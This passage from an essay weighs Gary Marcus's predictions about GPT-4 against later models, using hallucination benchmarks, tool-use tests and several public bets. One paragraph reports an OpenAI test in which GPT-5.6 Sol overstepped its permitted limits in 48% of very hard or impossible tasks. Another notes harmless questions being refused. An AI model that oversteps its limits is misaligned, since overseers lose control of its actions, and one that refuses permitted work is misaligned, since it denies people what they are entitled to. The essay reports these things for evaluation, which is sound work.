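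The physical part of Marcus's prediction has held up better. On Kelly and colleagues' strict score, GPT-6.2 Astra got 98.3% for mathematics and rule-following but about 90% for both spatial questions and picture questions. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People showed the opposite pattern and did best on pictures. These results only partly support Marcus, because misreading a picture is different from misunderstanding physics.

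In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. GPT-4's critics had described the same errors, and much stronger models evidently still make them, though such errors now account for few of their failures.

Marcus also predicted that GPT-4 would either resist medical questions or "occasionally" give dangerous nonsense. A single bad answer would confirm this prediction, so it is little help in judging whether GPT-4's medical advice was better or worse than he expected.

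### Hallucinations

Marcus's third prediction was that fluent hallucinations would remain common and easy to induce. An example came within weeks, in April 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, accused a lawyer of sexual harassment. Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance* that the chatbot had misread an opinion article that reported the opposite.

One example doesn't show how common such errors are. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured them since November 2025 with a set of difficult factual questions, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model may decline to answer. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, the hallucination rate is

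wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not know the full answer, and excludes correct answers. In the first results, which Artificial Analysis announced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Later figures come from the firm's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and its October results. The firm added a figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

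| Model | Measured | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | November 2025 | 51% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

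In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so figures from before and after that month are not strictly comparable. Even so, the rates in the table do not decline steadily. Llama 3.1, a model of roughly GPT-4's ability, had a lower rate than OpenAI's best model two years later.

A high rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are false, because stronger models know more of the answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 54. If a is its share of right answers, then

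a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54,

which gives a ≈ 0.59. It therefore got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest.

Hallucination rates also vary greatly with the choice of test. On launch day, OpenAI's announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% and then as 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Artificial Analysis put the rates at 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol.

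Marcus was right about GPT-4-class systems. His later view that such faults are inherent in the technology is harder to defend after Gemini 4 Argon's 4%, though that isn't zero. According to Artificial Analysis, much of the problem arises because most tests reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess. If that is correct, better incentives can reduce hallucinations without a new architecture.

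In his third prediction, Marcus also expected models to become a growing source of misinformation. In January 2025 he wrote that AI-generated misinformation had spread but had done less harm than he feared. He also expected safeguards to be sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions 1.6% of the time, so excessive caution remains a problem.

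### Connecting a model to other programs

Marcus's fourth, more specific prediction was that programmers would not be able to "simply and directly" connect GPT-4 to a database or virtual assistant and get "predictable results". An ordinary program needs input in an exact format, so it can break if a chatbot adds a friendly sentence before the data.

Early experience supported him. In August 2023, Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave GPT-4 mathematics and science problems along with access to either Wolfram Alpha, which does calculations, or Code Interpreter, which runs code that the model writes. In many cases GPT-4 did not call the program.

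Developers have since solved the problem of format. With function calling, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023, a programmer gives the model a list of actions and the information each one needs. If a customer asks whether an order has shipped, the model writes the name of the look-up action and the order number. An ordinary program then searches the database and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes a reply. OpenAI added structured output in 2024. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the required format, so the receiving program can always read the output. Both were standard features by 2026, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists them for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

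The model can format its output correctly and still look up the wrong order or misunderstand what the customer wants. Marcus had predicted this difficulty in matching users' words to their intentions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis tested models on business tasks that involve several simulated office programs, scoring them on the share of each task's objectives they completed without breaking the rules. GPT-6 Astra led with 69%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%, so someone still has to check the work.

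Coding agents, which let a model read and edit files, run code, look at the errors and try again, show most clearly how outdated Marcus's prediction has become. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's agent Codex, scored 68% on one set of programming tasks and 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line jobs. These are hard tests, so the scores understate how well agents do routine work. A model that spends hours operating other software is clearly connected to it, so the prediction now holds only for the reliability of the results.

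### General intelligence, alignment and scaling

The fifth prediction said that GPT-4 by itself would not be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks. Marcus said that, without outside aids, it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Nor would it drive a car reliably, or make a robot as versatile as Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. These predictions are clear enough to test, but they were easy to get right. GPT-4 took in text and still images and had no means of steering anything, so the condition "by itself" made failure with cars and robots almost certain.

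Researchers now test the robot example directly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a simulation in which language models control a humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. Ten simulated tasks are still far from what Rosie does. Epoch also found that no model met its standard for employees on any task, which suggests that today's models cannot take on arbitrary work.

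Marcus called GPT-4 a "turbocharged pastiche generator", good for brainstorming and first drafts. This description understated the abilities of even GPT-4, which could write working programs, and it is wrong about later models that solve open problems in mathematics.

Marcus's sixth prediction was that alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want and to act within shared human values, would remain a critical, unsolved problem. He was right, but the prediction was a safe one, because few people in the field expected OpenAI to solve alignment within months and he did not say what a solution would look like.

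Narrower tests are more informative. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model oversteps its permitted limits when a task is very hard or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in 2026, still did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement in one kind of behavior.

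It is too early to score the seventh prediction. Marcus wrote that scaling (training bigger models on more data) would help only up to a point, and that trustworthy AGI would need more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. He expected the field to shift its focus within a decade, and historians in 2043 to conclude that it had relied too much on language models at first. Reasoning models improved largely through a new kind of training, which supports his claim about scaling but so far counts against his claim about what AGI would need.

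### How Marcus scored himself

In April 2023, less than a month after GPT-4's release, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance* that "Not one of my predictions about GPT-4 proved to be incorrect". The claim was premature for the seventh prediction, which was about a future AGI, but fair for most of the others.

Marcus was more careful in his January 2025 review, where he also made 25 predictions for the year ahead. He wrote that the seven had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with number seven still pending. That is generous on the fourth prediction, since function calling and structured output were available by then. He also glossed over o1, a 2024 model that reasoned much better than GPT-4, although o1 still failed most of the longer planning problems, consistent with the second prediction.

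In the same review, Marcus scored a separate set of seven forecasts from March 2024, mostly about business. He had expected many models at GPT-4's level but no great advance beyond it, a price war, little lasting advantage for any company, and modest profits and corporate adoption. He called these "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. Only the forecast that hallucinations would have no robust solution overlaps much with the 2022 set. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding.

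In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Marcus reissued the seven predictions. He explains in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* that he replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines, including those about medical advice and about bad actors copying much of GPT-4. Reusing the text showed how little he thought had changed. The predictions about reasoning and hallucination held for GPT-5 too. It failed 155 of the 360 planning problems in Corrêa and colleagues' test, and its hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, the best model on Artificial Analysis' first list. The prediction about connecting a model to other programs was much weaker by then, because programmers were already using coding agents.

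Marcus's bolder predictions turned out worse. In the April 2023 essay, he wrote that GPT models on their own don't do scientific discovery and that they "regurgitate ideas; they don't invent them". He added that making things up "always will be" their forte. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 contradict his claims about discovery and invention, even where a proof checker was involved, because the model still had to come up with the idea.

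### Failures that larger models fixed

Some of Marcus's critics assessed his record by testing newer models on the specific questions he had used to show older models' failures.

In *My Bet* (June 2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an improved version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's January 2020 essay. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model has to give the total. GPT-2 had answered five, and the newer model answered three. The newer model got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marks them.

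Alexander then gave the improved version six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an article by Marcus and Ernest Davis. In one, someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead," while the improved version had the drinker take a sip to check the taste. Alexander scored the improved version's answers 4.5 out of 6. He concluded that each failure Marcus found tended to disappear within a year or two, so none of them showed that such models would always lack some kind of intelligence.

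Retesting a model only on questions it has failed can overstate its improvement, because language models choose words partly at random and will get some of those questions right by luck on a second attempt. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, report 71 successes (45%), 70 failures and 16 flawed answers on their original 157 tests. In the extreme case where every answer was pure luck with a 45% chance of success, an unimproved model would get at least four of six old failures right about one time in four. The newer GPT-3 was almost certainly better than the old one, but six prompts are weak evidence of how much better.

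Marcus replied by offering to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They largely agreed about GPT-4 but disagreed about what its failures meant. Marcus thought they showed that it lacked the ability to model the world. Alexander suspected that this ability develops gradually out of simpler pattern matching, and pointed out that a five-year-old he tested scored 73% on the questions, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether scaling would be enough.

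Unlike Marcus, Alexander attached probabilities to his own forecasts:

| Alexander's forecast, June 2022 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% |
| AGI, when it comes, descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
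| The same, without deliberately added systems of the kind Marcus recommends | 66% |
| The same, with no further major change of approach at all | 40% |

The first prediction has surely come true, since Marcus himself called GPT-4 "legitimately amazing". The second looks likely. Alexander suggested beating a ten-year-old as a test, and the best models now outscore individual adults on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, though not with perfect consistency. The other three depend on AGI, like Marcus's seventh prediction. People will probably also disagree about whether training models to reason was a major change of approach.

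When GPT-4 came out, a forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that it correctly answered all 15 prompts Alexander had used. Commenters immediately worried that OpenAI had trained it on those prompts. One strongly suspected that the company had done so on purpose, and recalled Marcus's advice never to test a model on well-known examples word for word. Another had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which slightly eases that worry.

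A third commenter argued that training on the published articles alone would not have helped GPT-4, because they contained the wrong answers, but Marcus and Davis had also explained some of the correct ones. For a dining table too wide for a doorway, for example, they recommended turning it on its side or taking off the legs. GPT-4 could have learned from these explanations without anyone at OpenAI intending it. But contamination can hardly explain GPT-4's wider improvement, which also appeared on unpublished questions.

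The same post challenged Marcus to write new prompts that would fool GPT-4 and mostly still fool GPT-5. This is a good test of his broader view, because questions that expose a lasting inability should stay hard. In February 2025, another post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argued that each of his lists had mostly stopped working by the next model. Similarly, each question in *Humanity's First Exam* had tripped up at least one model in mid-2026, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra answered nearly 98% of them correctly on a single try. Alexander was right that individual failures rarely last, although Marcus was also right that people would keep finding new ones.

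### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, lost confidence in his skepticism faster than any other skeptic in this section. ChatGPT had earned a D on his autumn 2022 labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked more like "mass hysteria" than a sensible reaction. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Barnett chooses the AI, it takes each exam only once, and Caplan grades it as he would a student.

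Three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest score on the test. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and perhaps a B in three years. He did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

His marking also partly supports the skeptics. GPT-4 got full marks on the two short questions about what a particular economist had argued, but 21 points out of 40 on the four that asked it to apply economic ideas. It missed, for instance, that licensing mechanics raises their wages if it reduces the supply of mechanics and leaves demand unchanged. It got 32 out of 40 on the two longer problems. A model that was good at recall and less good at reasoning could get an A, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

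Caplan first suspected that his blog post about ChatGPT's exam was in the training data, but knowledgeable friends told him it was not. He then gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest score in the class. This is much better evidence than the retake, because no earlier exams from the course existed. In *On overexcitable children*, Scott Aaronson praised Caplan for admitting his mistake and quoted his verdict that after decades of false alarms from AI enthusiasts, "GPT-4 is the wolf".

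Another economist got a very different result. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* describes a nine-question exam from a second-year course at the University of Rochester, on which ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4. Both exams were in undergraduate economics, so GPT-4's grade evidently depended heavily on who wrote the questions and how they marked the answers. Caplan had good reason to change his mind about how fast AI was improving, but his exams alone could not show that GPT-4 understood economics.

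### Whether GPT-4 would be useful

In *gpt-4 prediction* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". For at least a year after its commercial release, nostalgebraist expected businesses to use it roughly as much as GPT-3 and for roughly the same work. nostalgebraist declined to guess what GPT-4 would be able to do, on the grounds that nobody could know. For example, no GPT model could yet read Morse code, and nothing in the research showed whether GPT-4 would be the first.

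nostalgebraist argued that language models were limited less by their size than by people's ignorance of how to use them, and compared OpenAI to a company that had discovered nuclear fission and sold it as a machine with thousands of mysterious knobs. In this view, human feedback only hid the problem, because it taught the model to play a helpful assistant without giving users any fixed account of what the assistant could do. nostalgebraist expected that an ordinary employee would try the model, find that it didn't work in any familiar sense, and use something else.

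nostalgebraist deliberately left the forecast vague but added one useful test. OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and barring a few unusual cases, either that projection or the forecast would come true, but not both. OpenAI's projection for 2024 was about $1 billion, and press reports put its actual revenue that year at around $3.7 billion. By this test, the forecast failed badly.

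Part of nostalgebraist's prediction still holds up. nostalgebraist had said that real transformation would mean businesses getting fundamentally new things, such as publishable novels or all the work of a junior programmer, and GPT-4 did not provide those in its first year. In his January 2025 review, Marcus also described corporate adoption as far more limited than most people had expected. But nostalgebraist was wrong to think that people would give up on a tool they did not fully understand. Millions paid for it and worked out uses as they went.
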